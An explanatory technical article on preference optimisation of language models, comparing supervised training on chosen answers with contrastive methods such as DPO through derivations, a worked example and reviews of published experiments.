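# Contrastive and supervised training signals in preference optimisation of language models

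## Supervised and contrastive training on the same preference pair

Preference optimisation trains a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train it on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. Preference optimisation usually follows SFT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the main role of preference training as shaping style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

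A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label that records which one a judge preferred. Researchers call the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Supervised training on chosen answers teaches the model to copy the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. Contrastive training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so part of each update pushes the rejected answer's probability down. The best-known contrastive method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

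Contrastive training uses information that supervised training discards, so one would expect it to do better, but researchers disagree about how much. When Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, some results suggested that reinforcement learning was important, while others found contrastive or even purely supervised methods sufficient. Comparing the two updates side by side makes the dispute easier to follow, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

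### Policies, pairs and the origin of the answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $m$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. The product of many token probabilities is tiny, so training uses its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-likelihood of about −69. Values closer to zero mean a more likely answer.

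*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair. The prompt is a question about how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. The chosen answer recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and includes a draft. The rejected answer recommends saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

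Rafailov and colleagues describe a recipe in which the model samples two answers to each prompt before preference training begins, and people label them. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, whose answers may come from other models or from human writers. Such a dataset is offline, meaning that it stays the same as the policy changes. On-policy data consist of answers sampled from the model during its own training. Standard DPO works offline, but *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online variants generate new preference data during training. The choice of data affects how probable a rejected answer is before training lowers its probability. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) point out that both answers in an offline pair are likely to have low probability under the model already,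 whereas answers sampled from the model tend to be more probable.

DPO also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of preference training, which is normally the SFT model. Where no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training on the chosen answers in the preference data. DPO then adds contrastive training to a model that has already been trained to imitate the chosen answers.

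### Copying the chosen answer

Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Supervised training on chosen answers minimises the negative log-likelihood of $y_w$, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Supervised training on a preference pair is ordinary SFT, with the chosen answer in place of a specially written demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues call it Preferred-FT, Tajwar and colleagues call it Pref-FT, and some later papers call it continual SFT.

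Zeng and colleagues show for demonstration data that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the distribution of the training answers to the policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy reproduces the chosen answers in the proportions in which they occur. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the weakness of pure imitation with a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. If half the relevant chosen answers repeated the error, a policy that fitted them perfectly would repeat it in half of its own.

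The supervised loss does not include the rejected answer $y_l$. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the chosen answer's probability lowers the total probability of all other answers. How that decrease is divided among them depends on the model's current probabilities.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

DPO rests on a model of how people choose between two things, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

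$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each reward with added random noise that follows a Gumbel distribution. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) treats the label as a single binary draw from this probability, so the label records which answer won but not by how much.

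Before DPO, the usual method had two steps. Developers fitted a separate reward model $r$ to the labels, and then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that scored well on it without moving too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The setting $\beta$ (beta) controls the strength of the penalty, and a smaller beta makes it weaker.

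This problem has a solution that one can write down. With a little algebra the objective becomes a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, so the best policy is that distribution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, and a smaller beta makes that factor grow faster. If one answer has a reward 1 unit higher than another's, a beta of 1 multiplies its odds over the other by about 2.7, while a beta of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

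The difficulty lies in $Z(x)$, the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible answer. Llama 3, a model that Zeng and colleagues use as an example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ different answers of 100 tokens. Nobody can compute that sum. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to read the equation backwards, solving for the reward in terms of the policy:

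$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. It therefore adds the same amount to the reward of both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

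which is positive for an answer that has become likelier since training began and negative for one that has become less likely. Putting implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, and maximising the likelihood of the labels, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A developer can minimise this loss much as they would train a classifier, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The policy that minimises it depends on how chosen and rejected answers are distributed in the data.

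### The gradient

The loss shows what DPO rewards, but its gradient shows what one update does to the model. A training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}_{\text{raise chosen}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{\text{raise rejected}}\Big)\Big]$$

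The "raise chosen" term is the supervised update on the same answer. DPO multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the update that would have raised the rejected answer. This subtraction is the negative gradient. Ren and Sutherland describe SFT as telling a model "what to do" and methods like DPO as also teaching it "what not to do".

The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy comes to separate the two answers correctly. At the start the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, and the weight is half of beta. With a low beta, the policy can move far from the reference model before the weight shrinks much. Rafailov and colleagues use a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.03 to 0.1. If beta is 0.1 and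 training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the sigmoid factor in the weight has fallen only from 0.50 to about 0.47. For it to reach 0.10, the odds between the two answers must have changed by a factor of more than three billion. This can easily happen over answers of several hundred tokens, because small changes per token multiply.

Tajwar and colleagues classify training methods by whether they sample on-policy, whether they reuse those samples, and whether they have a negative gradient, which pushes down the probability of some answers. DPO and supervised training on chosen answers are both offline, so only the negative gradient separates them in this scheme. But DPO also has a reference model and a weight that the plain supervised loss lacks. If DPO does better in an experiment, some of the improvement may come from these parts rather than from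 the negative gradient.

### One step on three answers

A small example shows where the probability goes. Suppose that only three answers to a prompt are possible. The policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected answer 0.3 and some other answer, which appears nowhere in the pair, 0.5. Each answer has its own score, or logit, $z$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

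$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

A gradient step that raises the log-likelihood of one answer adds to each logit a target (1 for that answer, 0 for the rest) minus the current probability. For the chosen answer, the differences are 1 − 0.2, 0 − 0.3 and 0 − 0.5. The contrastive step, here without its weight, subtracts from these the differences for the rejected answer, which are −0.2, 0.7 and −0.5. Both steps in the table have size 1.

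| | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Supervised step: change in logit | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Supervised step: new probability | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive step: change in logit | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Contrastive step: new probability | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The supervised and contrastive steps raise the chosen answer to almost the same probability, but they take it from the two alternatives in different proportions. Supervised training takes probability from every alternative and pushes down hardest on the most probable one. Here that is the other answer, which supplies nearly three quarters of the chosen answer's gain. The rejected answer goes from 0.6 to 0.73 times as likely as the other answer, because the supervised step does not use the information that it was rejected. In the contrastive step, the rejected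 answer supplies about three quarters of the gain. The other answer's logit does not change, because its −0.5 appears in both halves of the update and cancels. It loses some probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

Lowering the rejected answer without raising the chosen one gives quite different probabilities, about 0.20, 0.12 and 0.68. Nearly all the freed probability goes to the other answer, because it was the likeliest of those remaining, and the chosen answer gains almost nothing. The negative gradient takes probability away from the rejected answer, but only the "raise chosen" half directs it to the chosen one.

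DPO's weight multiplies both halves of the contrastive step, so restoring it makes the step much smaller without changing the balance between them. With beta at 0.1, the first weight is 0.05, and the probabilities become roughly 0.211 for the chosen answer, 0.287 for the rejected answer and 0.502 for the other answer, which now gains slightly. With small steps, this happens whenever the rejected answer is more probable than the chosen one, because the rejected answer then loses more probability than the chosen one gains.

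Neither the example nor the two losses contain enough information to determine whether leaving 0.43 on the other answer is better than leaving 0.31. In a real model, "other" covers a vast number of answers, some better than the chosen one and many worse. If most of them are poor, it is useful that the supervised step takes probability from all of them. If the model's remaining probability is largely on good answers, and the rejected answer represents a specific fault, the contrastive step does less damage to the good answers.

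Real models also differ from the example in ways that particularly affect the contrastive step. An answer is a sequence of tokens, and the cancellation holds only where the two answers share the same text so far. Once they diverge, the two halves of the update act on predictions made in different contexts. The answers also share the network's parameters instead of having separate logits, so making a rejected answer less likely can do the same to similar answers. With separate logits, a contrastive step always makes the chosen answer more likely, but in a real network it can make that answer less likely. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, and others call this effect likelihood displacement.

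### Two meanings of "contrast"

So far, "contrast" has referred to the loss, which is contrastive if it contains a term that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Much of the literature also uses the word for a property of the data. Pan and colleagues, for example, use "contrastiveness" to mean the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. "Quality gap" is a clearer name for this.

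The quality gap between the two answers and the downward push on the rejected one can vary independently. If we replace the rude rejected answer in the professor email example with one only slightly less gracious than the chosen answer, the quality gap shrinks, but DPO's loss keeps the same form and still pushes the rejected answer down. If we restore the rude answer but train on the chosen answer alone, the gap is wide again, but nothing in the loss pushes the rejected answer down. DPO also does not receive the size of the gap as an input, because the label records only which answer was preferred. The margin between the two implicit rewards differs from the quality gap because it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on that pair, and it starts at zero regardless of how good or bad the answers are.

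Evidence about one kind of contrast therefore does not settle questions about the other. Suppose a researcher runs DPO several times with the same chosen answers and progressively worse rejected ones, and the results barely change. That would be evidence that the quality gap matters little over the range tested, but it would not show that the push down is useless, because every run included it. To learn about the push down, the researcher would have to remove it and keep the data the same. That comparison would measure the value of the push down on pairs with one particular quality gap, and would provide little evidence about what would happen if the rejected answers were much better or much worse.

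## What contrast was expected to add: the first comparisons of 2023

In 2023, several groups compared supervised training on chosen answers with contrastive training on preference pairs. They had reasons to expect the contrastive loss to do better, some of which predated DPO.

### The expected benefits

The simplest reason to expect contrast to help was that copying good answers doesn't show a model what to avoid. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) pointed out that standard training treats every text as an example to imitate. They argued that some faults persist however much text the model sees, while a fairly small number of negative examples can reduce them. Toxic replies are one such fault, because people online often answer one toxic remark with another, and a model that imitates them learns to do the same.

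In an essay on reinforcement learning for language models, Goldberg (2023) gave a version of this argument from learning theory. A teacher who only shows examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones. The teacher can't do this if the learner proposes its own answers and the teacher truthfully marks the wrong ones. In an offline preference dataset, however, somebody else chose the rejected answers, and they may not resemble the model's own mistakes. The argument therefore supports negative feedback on a model's own answers more strongly than it supports DPO on fixed pairs.

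Another worry was that supervised training also raises the probability of rejected answers. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) demonstrated this in *ORPO*, shortly after the first comparisons, by training OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between dialogue answers. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones. In the three-answer example, the supervised step lowered the probability of the rejected answer, but real answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so learning to write one can make the other more likely. Some of this rise is harmless, because the model is learning to write dialogue in general. The problem is that the model does not learn to distinguish the good answer from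 the bad one.

Finally, a comparison contains information about reward that a single example lacks. The chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be poor. Supervised training would copy a poor chosen answer, whereas a contrastive loss can use the information about which answer is better. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, noted that the reference summaries in common datasets often come from web pages and may not be very good, which limits what a model can gain by imitating them. Comparisons also had a practical advantage, since people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov and colleagues observed.

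### Unlikelihood training and SLiC-HF

Researchers had already used negative terms to fix a narrower problem. Language models of the late 2010s tended to repeat themselves, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the likelihood objective itself. At each position $t$ they added a penalty on a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

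The first term is ordinary supervised training on the correct token $x_t$. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, grows as the model gives unwanted tokens more probability. The unwanted tokens were those that had already appeared in the text, apart from the correct next one. In a later stage, the model wrote its own continuations, and the loss penalised phrases that the model repeated.

The method cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 52% to 1.3% under beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation. The share in human text was 0.6%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the baseline's 82% of the time. But a simple rule could find the unwanted tokens here, whereas a preference label marks a whole answer as rejected without showing which words were at fault. A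 method that reduced repetition would therefore not necessarily work with preferences.

SLiC-HF, which appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO, did use preferences. Its loss combines a margin between the two answers with a supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

Zhao and colleagues set the margin $\delta$ to 1, so the first term drops to zero once the chosen answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to copy a target answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, which is either a human-written summary or the best of several samples from the model. This keeps the policy close to the SFT model, much as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning.

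They tested the loss on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using a model with 770 million parameters. A larger ranking model, trained on the same human preferences, judged the smaller model's summaries against human-written ones.

| Training after SFT | Win rate | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Supervised, on human-preferred summaries | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Supervised, on the best of 8 samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
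| SLiC-HF, on human-labelled pairs | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, on ranked samples from the model | 85.5% | 37.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fifth rows. Both include supervised training on the best of eight samples, and the fifth adds the margin term, which raises the result by 20 percentage points. Summaries also became a third longer, and judges often favour longer summaries. However, human raters who saw 100 posts picked the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the supervised one 5% of the time, and SLiC-HF kept its lead among summaries of similar length.

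The result on human-labelled pairs is less secure. Summaries kept getting longer throughout training, so Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose which version of the trained model to keep. They then used the same ranking model to calculate the 82.9% figure.

### The DPO paper's own comparison

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with a different model and source of pairs for each.

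| Task | Model | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review positively | GPT-2-large | The model's own samples, ranked by a sentiment classifier | Classifier score against KL divergence from the reference model |
| Summarise a Reddit post | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Human preferences between samples from a similar SFT model | GPT-4's preference against human-written summaries |
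| Answer a single query | Pythia-2.8B | HH-RLHF, with answers from an unknown large model | GPT-4's preference against the chosen answers in the test set |

The baselines included Preferred-FT (supervised training on the chosen answers), Unlikelihood, and PPO (the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for preference optimisation).

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs on the sentiment task, with different settings and each policy tested every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier that defined success. The way the pairs were built put Preferred-FT, which trains only on the chosen answers, at a disadvantage. For each prompt the model wrote four continuations, which make six pairs. The best continuation is the chosen answer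 in three of them, the second best in two and the third best in one. A sixth of Preferred-FT's training examples were therefore third-best continuations. A contrastive loss pushes the third-best continuation down in two pairs and up in only one.

In summarisation, DPO's win rate was about 61%, against 57% for PPO at its best. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from. The chosen summaries came from a similar model, so they were probably not much better than what GPT-J could already write. The SLiC-HF results fit this explanation, since supervised training on human-preferred summaries added 7 points, while training on the best of eight samples added 20. Supervised training can do much more when the chosen answers are clearly better than the model's usual output.

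For dialogue, the team applied DPO to the Preferred-FT model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the chosen answers in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers from the Preferred-FT model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment shows that adding DPO to supervised training helped, but not how much a second round of supervised training would have added.

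### Why plain unlikelihood failed

The Unlikelihood baseline raised the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. Rafailov and colleagues credited the idea to Welleck and colleagues, whose 2019 loss behaves very differently. That loss pushes down an unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's probability $p$, so the push fades as the token becomes rare. Lowering $\log p$ directly, as the baseline does, gives a push proportional to $1-p$, which grows as the token becomes rare. At a probability of 1%, the first push is 0.01 and the second is 0.99. A log-probability also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making the rejected answer less likely.

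Rafailov and colleagues kept the unlikelihood baseline in the sentiment experiment, but it produced nonsense on harder tasks. One sample summary consists almost entirely of the word "when", repeated dozens of times, the kind of failure that the original unlikelihood training corrected. They blamed "unconstrained likelihood minimization" and left the method out of the summarisation and dialogue results.

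They also took the failure as evidence that DPO's weight matters. With a coefficient of 1, the baseline's update is exactly DPO's gradient without the weight. The weight shrinks, so DPO gradually stops updating on pairs it already ranks correctly. With the higher beta they used for summarisation, this happens fairly soon. The sigmoid factor falls to 0.10 once the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of 81.

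This explanation is plausible, but the published evidence for it is a handful of bad summaries. The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference model, and the test cannot separate their effects. SLiC-HF also avoided collapse on the same summarisation task without either of them, using a supervised term and a margin loss that falls to zero once the margin is met. Plain unlikelihood had no limit on how far it pushed down the probability of rejected responses, and DPO's weight is one way to provide one.

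### What these comparisons left open

The DPO paper made a good case that its method worked better than supervised training on the same pairs, but it gave much weaker evidence about why. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters. Each task had a single source of chosen answers, so imitation may have done badly because the model could learn little from those particular answers. Rafailov and colleagues also did not vary the rejected answers while holding the chosen ones fixed, so their results cannot test the common belief that a larger quality gap between the two helps. Tajwar and colleagues examined the negative gradient separately in 2024.

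Two papers from October 2023 added a missing control, further supervised training from the same starting point. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained Mistral 7B on ordinary example conversations. They then trained it for one more pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four answers to each prompt. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten, the starting model scored 6.64. DPO raised this to 7.00, while supervised training on the top-rated answers lowered it to 6.19. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, DPO beat the starting model by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, while supervised training lowered the score by 7 points. DPO without the initial supervised training scored only 4.76 on MT-Bench, partly because the model had not learned the format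 of a conversation.

Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, gave supervised training a better chance. They assumed that stronger models write better answers, so they took the chosen answers from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from the older InstructGPT. They started from LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned for one epoch on ChatGPT's answers. They then used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with one fine-tuned only on ChatGPT's answers, using two sets of prompts.

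| Further training | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | Win rate, WizardLM prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1 epoch | 65.1% | 71.3% |
| DPO, 1 epoch | 70.4% | 66.2% |
| Supervised, 3 epochs | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| Supervised, 3 epochs, then DPO, 1 epoch | 77.3% | 80.6% |

After one epoch, whether DPO or supervised training did better depended on the prompts. An epoch of DPO took 12 hours on the hardware used, compared with 4 for supervised training. Three supervised epochs therefore took about as long as one epoch of DPO, and they did slightly better on AlpacaEval. Contrast helped most clearly when DPO followed the longer supervised training.

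When Xu and colleagues started from the raw LLaMA model instead, supervised training on GPT-4's answers slightly beat DPO on AlpacaEval, by 61.2% to 59.6%. SLiC had done well on summaries but reached at most 41.3% here. Replacing the rejected answers, which came from InstructGPT, with better ones from ChatGPT lowered DPO's win rate to 56.0% but raised SLiC's from 22.9% to 41.3%.

### Small models in 2026

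A more recent study found almost no difference between the two kinds of training. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy and DPO alone 89.46%. DPO after three epochs of SFT reached 89.77%, and after nine epochs 90.05%. They ran each setting once and selected the models on the same 40,430 items they used for testing. The best setting got about 73 more of those items right than SFT alone.

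The near-tie is unsurprising, because the task has only two possible answers. The chosen answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is the wrong one, so raising one necessarily lowers the other. If $z_w$ and $z_l$ are their logits, the supervised loss is

$$-\log p_w=-\log\sigma(z_w-z_l)$$

Feng and Yang write the DPO loss without a reference model, which gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\log p_w-\log p_l)\big)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w-z_l)\big)$$

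The two losses differ only in the factor beta, which Feng and Yang set to 0.2. They attribute DPO's success without SFT to how closely the two signals resemble each other. Supervised training already lowers the probability of the only wrong answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about contrast in open-ended writing. DPO added somewhat more when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen. There it raised the score from 87.70% to 88.48%. Switching from LoRA to training every parameter made a bigger difference than adding DPO.

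Their second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, does separate the losses, because a poem has far more than two possible continuations. Shakespeare's lines were the chosen answers and the model's own attempts were the rejected ones. Three ways of building the pairs gave gains over SFT of 0.19, 0.28 and 0 points on chrF, a score out of 100 for overlap with the original text. With only 65 to 97 distinct prompts, DPO had little training data, and repeated sampling from a single SFT model alone produced a standard deviation of 0.28. chrF also rewards reproducing Shakespeare's wording, which supervised training teaches directly.

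## A controlled comparison in 2024: when pushing down bad answers helps

Most early experiments compared complete methods, so they could not show how much pushing down the rejected answer contributed. Tajwar and colleagues built tasks in which they could control how far the best answers were from what the model already wrote. They found that pushing down rejected answers helps a great deal when good answers are unlikely under the reference model, but makes little difference when good answers are already likely.

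### Sorting the methods

The table sorts common methods by two features from the classification by Tajwar and colleagues, on-policy sampling and the negative gradient.

| | Pushes some answers down | Only raises answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy | PPO, REINFORCE, on-policy DPO | ReST, on-policy best-of-N, on-policy RWR |
| Uses a fixed dataset | DPO, IPO | Supervised training on chosen answers, offline best-of-N, offline RWR |

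Best-of-N samples several answers to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward, and ReST repeats a similar process over several rounds. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on every sample but gives high-reward samples much more weight. IPO, which is related to DPO, moves the margin between two answers towards a fixed value.

REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning algorithm like PPO, and neither needs preference pairs. They still have a negative gradient, because developers usually subtract the average reward before each update. An answer with below-average reward then gets a negative weight, and the update makes it less likely.

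The bottom row of the table matters most for the value of contrast, since neither side gets fresh samples.

### Ten-token answers

The simplest task is a bandit problem, in which the model gives one answer and receives one reward. The prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the answer is ten tokens from the same vocabulary. The model is a small transformer with 0.9 million parameters. The reward is known exactly, so errors in a reward model cannot affect the result.

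The reference policy favours tokens around number 15. Each token $a$ earns a reward that peaks at a token $c$, and the answer's reward is the average over its ten tokens:

$$r(a)=\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a-c}{10}\Big)^2\right)$$

In the "near" version of the task, $c$ is 20, which the reference policy already produces often. In the "far" version, $c$ is 70, which it produces about one-eighth as often. Over ten tokens, this makes the best answer about a billion times less likely in the far version than in the near version.

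With fixed data, IPO found a better policy than best-of-N or RWR in the far version. In the near version, the gap between IPO and RWR, the better of the two supervised methods, was smaller. When Tajwar and colleagues shortened the answers to one token, best-of-N did better than IPO in the near version.

They also added a negative term to best-of-N:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+\alpha\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

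There were ten samples per prompt and $\alpha$ was usually 1, so each update raised the probability of one answer and lowered that of the other nine. This loss can fall without limit, like that of the plain unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper, so training stopped pushing an answer down once its probability fell below a threshold. The new version did much better than ordinary best-of-N on both rewards and came close to IPO. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that the negative gradient helps, because the samples and the supervised term stayed the same, and the loss contains neither a reference model nor DPO's weight.

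A limit on how much imitation can raise an answer's probability helps explain why it struggled in the far version. An answer can only be the best of ten samples if it is among the ten, so a model that imitated the winners perfectly would give no answer more than ten times its probability under the reference policy. For chosen answers from pairs sampled from the reference policy, the limit is two times. IPO's setting in these experiments corresponds to changing the odds between two answers by a factor of about 22,000. Fresh sampling relaxes the limit on imitation because each new round can multiply an answer's probability again.

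### Length tasks

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models on preferences about length. This let them measure true success while still learning from preference pairs.

| Task | Preferred answer | Are the best answers likely under the reference model? | Offline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | No | DPO much better than supervised training |
| Mode Length | The one closer to the average length of 203 | Yes | About the same |
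| Skew Length | The shorter one, in a dataset where 95% of answers were cut short | No | DPO much better than supervised training |

In Min Length, offline DPO reduced the average length to 1.0. It did better than two methods that use fresh samples, PPO (20.5) and on-policy RWR (65.5), though the results for both varied a lot between runs. In Skew Length, offline DPO reached an average of 11.8, while on-policy DPO reached zero.

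Results on these tasks support the claim about distance from the reference model, but Min Length and Skew Length also suit contrastive training unusually well. In both, a shorter answer is always better, so a policy that keeps moving away from the longer answers keeps improving until it writes nothing. Training a model to imitate the shorter answers doesn't push it to write anything shorter than they are. With most real preferences, going further in the same direction eventually makes answers worse.

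### Real preference data

Tajwar and colleagues ran their full-scale tests on two datasets. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, Pythia-1.4B generated two answers to each prompt and a reward model labelled them. For UltraFeedback, they started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 conversations, and the answer pairs came from stronger models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On both datasets, DPO raised the average reward much more than supervised training on the chosen answers did.

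Tajwar and colleagues explain this by citing evidence that preference labels favour much longer answers than a reference model usually writes, which would put real preference data in the "far" category. Their explanation is plausible, but the length tasks test the idea more directly because the researchers set the distance themselves.

DPO also got more tuning. The search covered five learning rates and four values of beta for DPO, or 20 combinations, but only four learning rates for supervised training. The highest rate for supervised training was half the highest for DPO. A wider search for supervised training might have narrowed the gap, but closing it would have taken a large improvement.

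Supervised training raised the log-likelihoods of both chosen and rejected held-out answers on both datasets, as Hong and colleagues had found with a smaller model, and the margin between them hardly grew. DPO widened the margin on both datasets. With Mistral-7B it made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, whereas with Pythia-1.4B it made both less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the answers in UltraFeedback were easier to separate because they came from models of different ability.

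### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues explain their results using two versions of KL divergence. Let $q$ be the distribution a developer wants and $p$ the current policy:

$$\text{Forward: }\;\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\qquad\text{Reverse: }\;\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Forward KL is large when the policy gives very low probability to an answer that is common in the target. Minimising it tends to spread the policy over all the good answers, which researchers call mode-covering. Reverse KL is large when the policy often produces answers that are rare in the target, but it increases little if the policy leaves out some of the good ones. Minimising it can concentrate the policy on a few good answers, which is called mode-seeking.

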